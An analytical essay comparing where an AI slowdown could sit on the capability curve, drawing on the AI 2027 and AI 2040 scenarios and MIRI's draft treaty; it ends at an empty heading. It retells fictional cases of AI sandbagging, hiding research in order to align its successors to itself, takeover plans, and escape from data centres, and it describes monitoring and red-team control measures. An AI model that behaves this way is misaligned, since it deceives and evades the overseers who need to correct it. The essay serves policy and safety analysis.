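# Where on the capability curve a race-free AI project should spend extra time

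## What choice does a project without rivals face?

A race-free AI project is a developer of advanced AI, or a group of developers under joint rules, that can slow down without anyone overtaking it. No such project exists. If one came about, most likely through an agreement between governments, it would have years to spare and would have to choose the level of AI capability at which to spend them.

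If a project without rivals can count on having ten years, it could stop at once and keep the systems it has, or let them improve a little each year. It could also continue at the usual speed until its systems are nearly as good as the best human researchers, stop there, and spend the rest of the decade studying those systems and using them to make their successors safe. People who advocate a slowdown have about ten years in mind. The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published the scenario *AI 2040* in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, talks about spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year in Axios' *First look* (2026).

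### The curve and the threshold

The project would use the extra time mainly for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend and to check whether they do. Checking this is as hard as achieving it. Developers train these systems on examples and rewards rather than writing rules for their behavior, so good behavior in a test has more than one possible explanation. A model may refuse a harmful request because it has the aims its developers wanted, or because refusing earned reward when people were watching.

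The capability curve is the path of general AI ability over time. Drawing it as one line is a simplification, because abilities advance unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures from November 2026, which show the company's agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also draws capability as a single line. He concedes that it has many dimensions but argues that the same reasoning applies, since a developer has to stay out of the unsafe regions however many dimensions there are. That seems right, but a project that stops "at expert level" still has to specify which skills it means, and alignment research may depend most on the skills that lag.

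Public AI in December 2026 is far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the best public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person most of a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models are weaker at tasks that need judgment. Staff at METR, the nonprofit that ran these tests, also had models design new AI evaluations and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled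 researcher a few days. Benchmarks probably overstate what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that for tasks models complete 80% of the time, the lengths estimated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times longer than what Google sees. Even so, a project that stopped "early" today would freeze systems that already do a good deal of professional work.

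The stretch of curve above this level differs from earlier ones because AI now contributes to AI research. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in capability that occurs when AI systems do this research and produce better systems, which speed up the research further. Suppose one step up the curve takes a year, and each step doubles the speed of the work toward the next. The following steps take six months, then three, and the whole endless series takes two years. If each step also requires twice as much work as the one before, every step still takes a year and there is no explosion. Some economic models predict an explosion. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study, mentions predictions that many years of progress at the current rate will happen within months.

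Recent evidence points the same way, though outsiders can check little of it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as it used to (1.3 to 3 times is plausible) and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR as having seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

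The AI Futures Project uses the term top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, for systems that are at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive work, but not vastly better. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. If that estimate is roughly right, a project that wants to stop just short of this point on the capability curve has to plan the stop well in advance.

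The danger threshold is the capability level above which a misaligned or misused system could cause a catastrophe that existing safeguards would not prevent. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, while a misused one serves a person who means harm. Because the threshold depends on existing safeguards, better security, monitoring and alignment methods raise it. Carlsmith describes the same limit as a "safety range", the most powerful AI that a developer can handle safely. The developer's task is to keep the most powerful AI it has built within that range.

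Nobody knows where the danger threshold lies, and companies set warning lines below it. Even whether a model has crossed a warning line can be unclear. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July 2026 was low. It also finds it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a point METR could not settle even with extensive access to private data. A careful project would therefore leave a safety margin by stopping some distance below its best estimate of the danger threshold.

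### What remains when the rivals are gone

In Carlsmith's model, safety depends on three abilities: making stronger systems safe, judging how risky a system is, and holding back when the risk is too high. Freedom from racing helps mostly with the third. A project that can wait still has to do the safety research and work out at what point the risk becomes too high.

A project without rivals can still have an accident. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt his group's plan for a negotiated slowdown, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Theft is another danger, because the thief becomes a rival. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the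 model itself. An agreement that included China would weaken its motive to steal, but criminals and other states would keep theirs.

An agreement can also fail because someone cheats or because it collapses. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the AI Futures Project's plan, discusses the group's concerns about both in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a government with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion in secret. To illustrate the risk of collapse, Alexander points to arms control. The START and New START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms keep improving during an agreement, and once a university-sized computer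 can train a dangerous system, inspectors can no longer find everyone who might be doing it.

Commercial pressure also remains. In the plan Alexander describes, the existing companies keep training and selling AI beneath a shared ceiling, and the economy grows at double-digit and even triple-digit annual rates. With that much money at stake, companies and voters would have reason to want the ceiling raised early.

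Different dangers favor spending the extra time at different capability levels. Accidents and theft do more harm when systems are stronger, which favors pausing at a low level. The chance that a treaty has broken down or a secret project has caught up rises every year, whatever the level, which favors pausing where a year of research achieves the most.

### Three ways to spend ten years

An early stop halts capability growth well below the danger threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for such a stop, which would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. The AI Futures Project calls this option Plan S. Under slow continuous growth, the project raises capability in small steps over the whole period and studies each generation of systems before training the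 next. In a capability hold, the project raises capability to just below the danger threshold, then keeps general capability fixed there for months or years while people study and use the systems. The AI Futures Project prefers a mixture called Plan A, with slow growth to top-expert level followed by a hold.

An invented example shows how the options differ. One unit of capability is a year of progress at the old speed, meaning the speed before AI began to accelerate research. The project starts at 0, and the danger threshold is 3.0. Under the early stop, capability stays at 0. Under slow growth, it rises by 0.3 a year. Under the hold, the project advances at the old speed to 2.5 and stays there, which leaves a safety margin of half a year's progress.

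| | Start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow continuous growth | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Capability hold | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The three plans also differ in how long people have systems within one year's progress of the threshold, at 2.0 or above. The early stop gives them no such years, slow growth about three and a third, and the hold eight. During those eight years, researchers can study something close to what they fear, with its help. The danger of spending so long there is that the true threshold may be lower than assumed. If it is 2.2 and not 3.0, the project with the hold crosses it early in the third year and stays above it for nearly eight years. Slow growth also crosses it, but only in the eighth year, after seven years of research. The early stop never comes near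 it, but anyone who wants to reach the threshold still has the whole climb ahead at year ten.

The example leaves out two important things. First, research during the ten years should raise the threshold, which is the reason for taking the time. Second, the old speed no longer applies. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is twice that speed, at which a project would use up a half-year margin in three months. A hold therefore needs a firm ban on research that raises capability, including research that the AI systems could do.

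### The pause debate of 2023

The question of when to pause AI development grew out of an argument about whether to pause it. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause, and that September the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the idea. Alexander reviewed the debate in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* and noted that the organizers could find nobody to defend a six-month pause. The other positions he found were a pause until regulators are ready, a total stop, no pause at all (the view of Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023)), and what he called a "surgical pause".

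A surgical pause requires deciding when to begin and how long to stop. It should begin right before dangerous AI arrives, on the reasoning that alignment research goes better with more advanced systems to experiment on. Its length depends on how far behind rivals are. If China is two years behind, the West can pause for just under two years. A project without rivals doesn't have to limit the pause to the size of its lead. Deciding when to begin is still as hard, because, as Alexander acknowledged, people may not know when dangerous AI is about to arrive.

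Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote that same autumn that the world was not ready for the AI that might be coming, and that if everyone shared his views, AI development would pause at once. He thought researchers could already learn a great deal from existing models, and he could not rule out that a modestly larger one would pose catastrophic risks. The pause would last until it was clear how to advance some distance at negligible risk, and a new one would begin before the risk grew, in a sequence that might take decades. After three years of fast progress, METR still rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models as low, so a stop in 2023 would probably have come well below the threshold. Nobody could have been sure of that at the time, which was a large part of Karnofsky's argument.

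An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued in the debate for conditional pauses. Development would halt when standard tests showed a set level of danger, for instance when a model could perform 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and running unaided, with 80% reliability. It would resume once the developer had shown that the risk would not arise. The researcher expected pauses to give safety researchers more time to work with powerful models, and expected people to become more willing to pause as the evidence of danger became clearer. In theory, the researcher preferred a worldwide ban on progress toward human-level AI, alongside one tightly monitored government project to build it safely, which would be very nearly a race-free project. The researcher set this option aside because hardly anyone in 2023 thought it realistic.

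## Where do published AGI scenarios place the slowdown?

Several groups have published scenarios for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Two of these scenarios, both from the AI Futures Project, follow a deliberate slowdown from beginning to end, but they place it at different points on the capability curve. In *AI 2027*, a company slows down after building a system better than any human at AI research. In *AI 2040*, governments intervene about a year before AI would have taken over that research, let capability grow slowly to top-expert level, and hold it there for years.

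### AI 2027: six months, after a retreat

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, month by month. By September 2027, OpenBrain has trained Agent-4. A single copy running at human speed does AI research better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times that speed. Its algorithms improve about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, which amounts to a year of progress every week. Progress isn't even faster because the copies have to wait for experiments, which need computing power.

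In *AI 2027*, the slowdown begins with suspicious test results. Agent-3, the previous model, monitors Agent-4 and finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to its network. Noise should make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been underperforming on purpose. Probes that read the network's internal activity also pick up signs of deception and takeover plans, though such probes often raise false alarms. The safety team describes the evidence in a memo, which someone leaks to the *New York Times* in October. A committee of company and government officials then votes 6–4 to slow down. In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

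OpenBrain first locks the memory shared by Agent-4's copies, so that they have to communicate in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work and get contradictory answers. They conclude that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to interpret neural networks and has hidden the solution so that it could align the next model to itself. The company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to Agent-3 and other older models. Its next model, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow, which makes it much less capable. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

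During the slowdown, AI systems do most of the intellectual work on alignment and all of the coding. By the scenario's estimate, a few hundred top researchers would need many years to do this work without AI. People read the experiment reports, argue about them, and study Safer-1's written reasoning to find out where training has gone wrong. The company then changes the training and tries again. If Safer-1 sped up alignment research as much as it speeds up research on algorithms, three months with the model would produce as much progress as five years at the old speed.

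Capability soon recovers. By January 2028, Safer-2 roughly matches the October version of Agent-4. In February, Safer-3 surpasses top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Safer-4 is a superintelligence in April, six months after the vote and only about two months after AI surpassed top experts.

OpenBrain moves at this pace because it is racing DeepCent, a Chinese rival that was two months behind at the time of the vote and has caught up by December. Some researchers ask for more time to check Safer-4, which a race-free project could have given them. OpenBrain goes ahead, although AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument that the model is safe.

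### AI 2040: five years at top-expert level

*AI 2040* starts from a similar world with somewhat later dates. In its default case, superintelligence arrives in 2030, only two months after TED-AI, which is about the same gap as in *AI 2027*. Plan A extends that gap to roughly five years.

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the 2028 American election, and repeated shocks from new models convince the government that it has lost control of events, so it reaches an agreement with China in 2029. Large-scale AI research then stops for about six months while the two governments set up ways to check on each other, according to *ai 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements. That schedule is tight, since Kokotajlo guesses in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, that a crash program started then would need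 six to eighteen months to get monitored data centers working. A six-month pause probably requires someone to have developed the monitoring equipment beforehand.

Development resumes under the shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. Kokotajlo compares the pace to that of the last couple of decades, without the speedup that automated research would bring. The systems reach top-expert level in the mid-2030s, and the governments stop capability growth at that level.

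Kokotajlo chose this level because he thinks it offers a lot of the benefits of AI without much of the risk. Systems that match top experts could double the world's output every year, and people could probably still control them, preventing harm even if the systems have bad aims, with fairly ordinary techniques. In Alexander's account for Astral Codex Ten, the AIs run in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence, so the slowdown has to come before one exists.

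Accounts differ on how long the halt lasts. Kokotajlo places it in the mid-2030s and, later in the same interview, in the late 2030s. Alexander writes of about ten years of work at this level, but he also dates superintelligence to 2040. A halt of about five years, from the mid-2030s to 2040, fits the scenario's dates best.

### What the AI systems do during the hold

In Plan A, the economy keeps growing after capability stops. GDP is already growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33, before the hold begins, which is fast enough to double the economy in under 14 months. Governments worried about instability limit growth to about one doubling a year by issuing tradable permits for computing power and robots, and they pay the proceeds to citizens. Alexander puts the annual payment at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans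 still have jobs.

One doubling a year still allows a 32-fold increase in computing power over a five-year hold. The governments would keep each system's ability fixed while the number of systems grew enormously. Much of the plan's safety depends on Kokotajlo's hunch that misalignment comes mainly from new kinds of AI design, so that running more copies of a familiar kind adds only slightly to the risk.

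The systems also work on alignment. Kokotajlo describes a sequence that begins well before the hold, with much heavier investment in control. Specially trained AIs try to get around the monitoring, and people strengthen it wherever they succeed. Researchers then experiment with training methods until, in the mid-2030s, they have systems that are honest as far as anyone can tell, though nobody can guarantee how they will behave in untested situations. After that, vast numbers of these systems take on the harder task of finding AI designs whose good behavior people can prove.

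He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers running at 100 times human speed could finish in a few years. *AI 2027* gives a reason to discount such numbers. Its 300,000 AI copies, each running at 50 times human speed, nominally equal 15 million researchers but speed up research only 50-fold. A large stock of computing power would help with experiments during the hold, but people would still have to read and judge the results.

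In both scenarios, developers use the slowdown to keep AI reasoning readable. Today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people and other models check it. A future design might be more efficient but reason in internal representations that nobody can read. Kokotajlo uses an invented figure, a factor of five, to illustrate how much efficiency developers would lose by refusing such a design. OpenBrain loses its lead when it returns to readable reasoning. Under Plan A, every developer refuses the more efficient design, and growing computing power makes up for the lost efficiency within a year or two.

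The two slowdowns also involve very different numbers of people. OpenBrain starts with about ten alignment researchers who know its most advanced models, adds several dozen from outside, and has brought in hundreds more by January. In Plan A, anyone can buy computing time in the research data centers and run experiments on the latest systems, and nearly all the algorithms become public. The transparency supplement predicts that this would speed up alignment research, because most of the people able to do it in 2026 have no access to the newest models. But about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would also leak to secret projects, by the authors' very rough estimate.

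### How the hold ends

In the scenario, the governments end the hold around 2040 because they have become convinced that alignment works. According to Alexander, they then give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders keep control of everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterward, although he thinks making it safe is harder than making a trustworthy top-expert system. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, Plan A lets the governments extend the hold for as long as they need.

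The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15%. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous system believing it is safe, mostly in the first years of the agreement, when they have little experience. On his view, then, mistaken approvals are a greater danger during the climb to top-expert level than during the hold.

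According to Kokotajlo, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more pessimistic about the same stretch. They expect decision-makers to approve systems that only seem aligned, before anyone has built an honest top-expert AI. If they are right, the hold begins with an AI workforce that nobody should trust, and more years at that level would not help much.

### Shorter slowdowns and unplanned ones

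*AI 2040* also briefly sketches other choices an American president might make. In Plan C, the government regulates AI companies during the intelligence explosion but never slows them by more than a few months, because it wants to stay ahead of China. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI projects. In both plans, negotiations have failed because the United States refused to let China verify American compliance. The slowdown comes while AI systems are already taking over the research on their successors, and its length depends on the American lead, not on progress in alignment research. Plan D has no slowdown, and Plan S stops development at the models that exist when the deal begins.

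In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce *AI 2040*, proposes a variant with no stopping level. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of computing power but let algorithms keep improving, which the commenter thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This resembles slow continuous growth more than a hold, since the extra time is spread along the whole remaining curve. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he would be very happy with a version of Plan A along these lines. He still prefers his own, partly because governments can destroy data centers if something goes wrong but can't uninvent an algorithm.

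Scenarios from other organizations help less in choosing the capability level at which to slow down. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five possible futures. In one, A Bright Winter, progress slows because the technology hits a ceiling, so researchers get extra time at whatever level it stalls. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes a Take-Off scenario in which misaligned systems pose severe risks and developers neglect safety because they are racing, so it has no deliberate slowdown either.

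The table compares the deliberate slowdowns, with the two stops in Plan A on separate lines.

| Slowdown | Capability level | Trigger | Length | What AI systems do meanwhile | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Above the best human AI researchers, then a step back | Signs of misalignment and a leaked memo | About six months | Most of the alignment research | Pressure from a Chinese rival |
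| *AI 2040*, pause of 2029 | About a year short of automated AI research | Agreement between the US and China | About six months | No large-scale AI research | Monitoring is ready |
| *AI 2040*, hold | Top experts in virtually all cognitive work | Systems reach the limit of what people can control | About five years | Most jobs, and alignment research | Governments accept that alignment works |
| *AI 2040*, Plan C | Partway through the intelligence explosion | American regulation without a deal | A few months at most | Research on their own successors | The lead over China runs out |

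### Forecast, recommendation and plot

None of these placements is a straightforward forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the committee's vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there. The slowdown starts above human level because the story branches there. They say that they don't endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending and that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Its trigger is also optimistic, since they think it very plausible that nobody would catch a model like Agent-4.

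Plan A mixes recommendation and prediction, and Kokotajlo concedes that readers have trouble separating them. He treats the main proposals as recommendations and everything else as a prediction of what would follow if governments adopted them. The agreement, the slow pace and the open research are recommendations. The growth and employment figures are predictions that hold only if the rest of the plan does. The American government's wisdom is neither, because, as Alexander explains, the authors assumed it and then tried to make every other country behave believably.

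The level of the hold is harder to classify. Kokotajlo recommends stopping around the level of human experts, but the agreement doesn't fix that level. It lets each country see the other's research, and the two then argue case by case about what to allow. The *ai 2040 transparency plan* lists the schedule of permitted capabilities among the matters they would still have to settle. The scenario separately predicts that two rival governments would both choose to stop at top-expert level while their economies were doubling every year, which seems to me less certain than the smooth storyline suggests.

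The year 2040 has the weakest basis. Alexander writes that superintelligence comes so soon after the handoff only for "narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long to be sure. Kokotajlo isn't certain that even a decade would be enough. The five years at top-expert level are therefore a poor guide to how long alignment research would take.

The AI Futures Project has some evidence about slowdown triggers from about 100 role-playing exercises, most of which begin a few months before AI automates AI research. According to Kokotajlo, the players who lead governments often let development continue and then suddenly reverse course, for instance after an AI has escaped from its data center, but they are usually too late. This looks more like *AI 2027* than Plan A, but it is only weak support for *AI 2027* because some of the games were part of the research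 for it.

About ten exercises instead began with an informal agreement between the United States and China on something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of the failures, governments cut the computing power for AI development so far that few people could work with the systems, and alignment research made little progress over several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. These games show one way a slowdown could use up years without making the next step safer, but they can't show how likely this outcome is, because a player decides whether the AIs are misaligned.

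The date of the agreement may be the weakest part of Plan A. Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but in *AI 2040* the governments don't reach their agreement until 2029. If his median is right, they would be too late to stop below that level and would face a choice more like OpenBrain's. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, partly because regulation wouldn't have to wait for the negotiations.

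## What do advocates of stopping early propose?

If an agreement reached in 2029 could come too late to halt AI development before AI research is automated, one response is to halt as soon as governments reach any agreement, with whatever models exist by then. The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that began with technical alignment research and has turned mainly to policy and public communication since 2023. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

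### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mainly proposes limits on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, under 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
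| New model, over 10²⁴ operations | Ban, with possible exemptions |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, over 10²³ operations | Ban |

The ban begins well below the frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft counts about 30 models that had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. People could keep using existing models, so capability would stay close to that of the best model trained before the agreement. It might still rise slowly, because new prompting methods can bring out unnoticed abilities in old models. A technical body would test for this and could tighten the limits.

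Limiting computation alone would not work for long, because algorithms improve. The draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After ten years at that rate, a training run that now takes 10²⁴ operations would need about 59,000 times fewer. The largest chip cluster that anyone could run without monitoring, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would complete it in roughly 18 minutes instead of two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars remain legal.

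The agreement has no end date. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, can amend it by consensus, so either country can block a loosening of the rules. A conference reviews the agreement every three years. A country may withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time.

The draft suggests tentative conditions for lifting the halt: alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse exist, and a globally monitored project does the building. MIRI's team thinks this could take decades. It grants that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but doubts that anyone can count on that being enough.

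### Why stop so low?

MIRI's team sets the limit below the level at which it expects any danger, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The team would rather risk losing years of benefits by stopping too early than risk everyone's lives by stopping too late.

Another reason to stop early is that enforcement is much less intrusive before anyone has trained a dangerous model. At that stage, inspectors need to watch only training. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe or do a large part of AI research, inspectors also have to watch what people use it for.

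This argument is weaker now than it was in 2025 because AI is already speeding up research at companies such as Anthropic. The draft's research ban relies partly on the small number of people who can do the forbidden work, probably thousands or tens of thousands, whom governments could interview and keep track of. Models with some of the same skills, running in permitted data centers, would weaken that check. An early stop in 2027 would probably need rules for using existing models as well as for training.

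### Aguirre's limit on combined abilities

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes prohibiting AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build systems that are superhuman at one narrow task, or broadly knowledgeable but dependent on constant supervision. Aguirre calls these systems Tool AI and wants more of them. To prevent systems from combining all three properties, governments would cap the computation used to train AI and the computation used to run it, and developers of the most dangerous systems would face strict liability for harm.

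Aguirre's proposal leaves more room for growth than MIRI's draft does, but it rules out the workforce that Plan A depends on. An AI that plans and carries out alignment research by itself at the level of the best human researchers has all three of Aguirre's properties. Tools that help a person search for a proof or inspect a neural network would presumably remain legal.

Aguirre also wouldn't lift the limit just because someone had solved alignment. Obedient superhuman systems could still concentrate power in a few companies, replace most workers and provoke a war between major powers. Humanity might one day choose to build such systems, but only by a deliberate common decision and once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely.

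### Plan S, as its critics would do it

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, prefers Plan A but has described the version of Plan S that he and his coauthors find most appealing. In this version, capability growth stops for at least three to five years, then resumes much more slowly than under Plan A, toward top-expert level and eventually superintelligence.

Lifland's preference comes mostly from his fear that the agreement won't last. He estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that it will dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If that risk were very low, he would consider the two plans about equally good, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would aim to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects make waiting dangerous too.

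A more drastic version would destroy much of the world's existing AI chips and the factories and machines that make them, so that the race could not restart at once if the agreement failed. An *AI 2040* author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 surviving chips would have a much larger advantage if nobody else had any. MIRI's draft leaves the chips in place as a compromise between safety and political feasibility, although without them a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild.

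### What people would do with the time

Much of the work MIRI has in mind does not require better AI. The draft's later stages include alignment research, protecting critical infrastructure, preparing for mass unemployment, preventing misuse and keeping power from concentrating. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on governance strategies adds that narrow AI could keep helping with biology and medicine during a long moratorium.

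During a pause, alignment researchers would have theory and the existing models to work with. Critics of pausing point out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the field had no general system to study and produced mostly theory, philosophical argument and a few toy experiments. The comparison is only partly fair, because a halt today would leave researchers with far more capable models, though they might still be unable to learn what they need from them.

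MIRI's rules would also hinder some alignment work. Training runs above 10²² operations may use only methods from an approved list, so a researcher with a new idea for training honest models could test it freely only on small models. A supporter of Plan A objected that banning AI research would badly slow alignment research, which needs computing power, money and capable models as well as time. A defender of the draft replied that a government safety team could ask the international body for more computing power, and independent researchers could confirm the need. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations and other activities that the technical body judges safe, so the amount of research permitted would depend on how often that body approves it.

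Some advocates also hope to make people more intelligent before anyone builds superintelligence. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks it very likely that reproductive genetics could raise children's intelligence by two standard deviations, or about 30 IQ points, and fairly likely that the gain could reach three to six standard deviations. Another expects methods that alter the genes of future children to work within a couple of decades, and thinks enhancing adults is much harder. The children would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, so genetic enhancement could matter in a halt of 40 or 50 years but would barely help a project that has ten.

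### What the two sides disagree about in AI

In 2026 a Lightcone staff member who writes as Raemon and supports a global shutdown listed the premises that seemed to separate his side from supporters of a "controlled takeoff", the gradual, supervised growth that Plan A describes. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project responded to each premise.

The largest factual disagreement is whether AI systems that people can still control could do the hard parts of alignment research. Supporters of a controlled takeoff want to raise capability to the highest level people can confidently control, then use those systems for that research. Skeptics expect any AI able to do the hard parts to be too dangerous and untrustworthy already. According to MIRI's draft, early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and stronger ones bring more risk of a takeover. Larsen said only that controlled AIs could plausibly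 do useful work. If that failed, he would switch to something else, such as enhancing human intelligence.

The two sides also expect different things from current alignment methods. Shutdown supporters tend to think that development goes badly by default and that the people in charge keep losing sight of the hard parts of the problem. Larsen agrees about the default but thinks that years of extra time would greatly improve the odds. He thinks that only someone who believes a very strong version of the claim that current plans are doomed would reject Plan A. That claim is too strong, because a person who gave current methods a reasonable chance could still prefer to stop early if building stronger systems added more risk than those systems removed. One commenter argued this, saying that alignment research is not held back by the kinds of work that current AI does well or soon will.

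Raemon had also listed the possibility that humans might survive an AI takeover and keep the Earth or the solar system. Larsen said he would still consider this an existential catastrophe. Another participant noted that the severity of a takeover doesn't affect which plan makes one least likely, and the group mostly dropped the point.

### What they disagree about in governments

Supporters of Plan S argue that its rule is easier to follow than Plan A's, since nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus in favor. Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide repeatedly, over years and across dozens of companies, whether the next system is safe enough, while the industry keeps its momentum. They would judge safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system won't cause a catastrophe, but nobody has found a dependable way to get regulators to tell good ones from bad.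 One commenter concluded that Plan A makes sense only if governments turn out to be surprisingly competent, and said that less corruption in the American government after the 2028 election would change his mind. He cited human cloning and, less confidently, nuclear power as technologies that societies have held back.

Lifland agrees that the first phase of Plan S is simpler and harder to get wrong, and that catastrophe from a misjudged increase in capability is more likely under Plan A. He replies that anyone who wants to resume growth later will need regulators who can make the same judgments, although those regulators would have had more time to prepare.

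The rule is more complicated in practice than it sounds. MIRI's draft has fifteen articles, several thresholds and a list of permitted methods, and somebody has to decide whether a piece of research would "significantly increase" general capabilities. The main advantage of stopping early is that mistakes are less dangerous. An inspector who wrongly approves a run of 10²³ operations has probably let through a model weaker than ones already in use, whereas the same mistake just below top-expert level may let through a system that can escape control.

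Larsen's main objection to a long shutdown was that governments would not keep it up, since agreements often broke down in his group's war games. Lifland guesses, though not confidently, that a shutdown would be the less stable of the two agreements, because better AI could help develop technology that holds an agreement together. A commenter suggested that a shutdown would be more stable, because a ban on new training is a natural place for rivals to stop and going beyond it could make the next limit harder to defend.

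Raemon and Larsen disagreed less about politics. Raemon thought that any governments able to carry out all of Plan A would be only two or three steps from a shutdown. Larsen suspected a shutdown would be somewhat harder but wasn't sure, because voters who distrust technology might prefer it to Plan A, which would automate much of the economy. Another participant doubted that leaders would keep to a shutdown, since most are over 50 and some might accept a one-in-five risk of extinction for the chance that superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. Raemon replied that if governments are likely to cheat, that counts against a controlled takeoff too.

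### Does an early stop have an exit plan?

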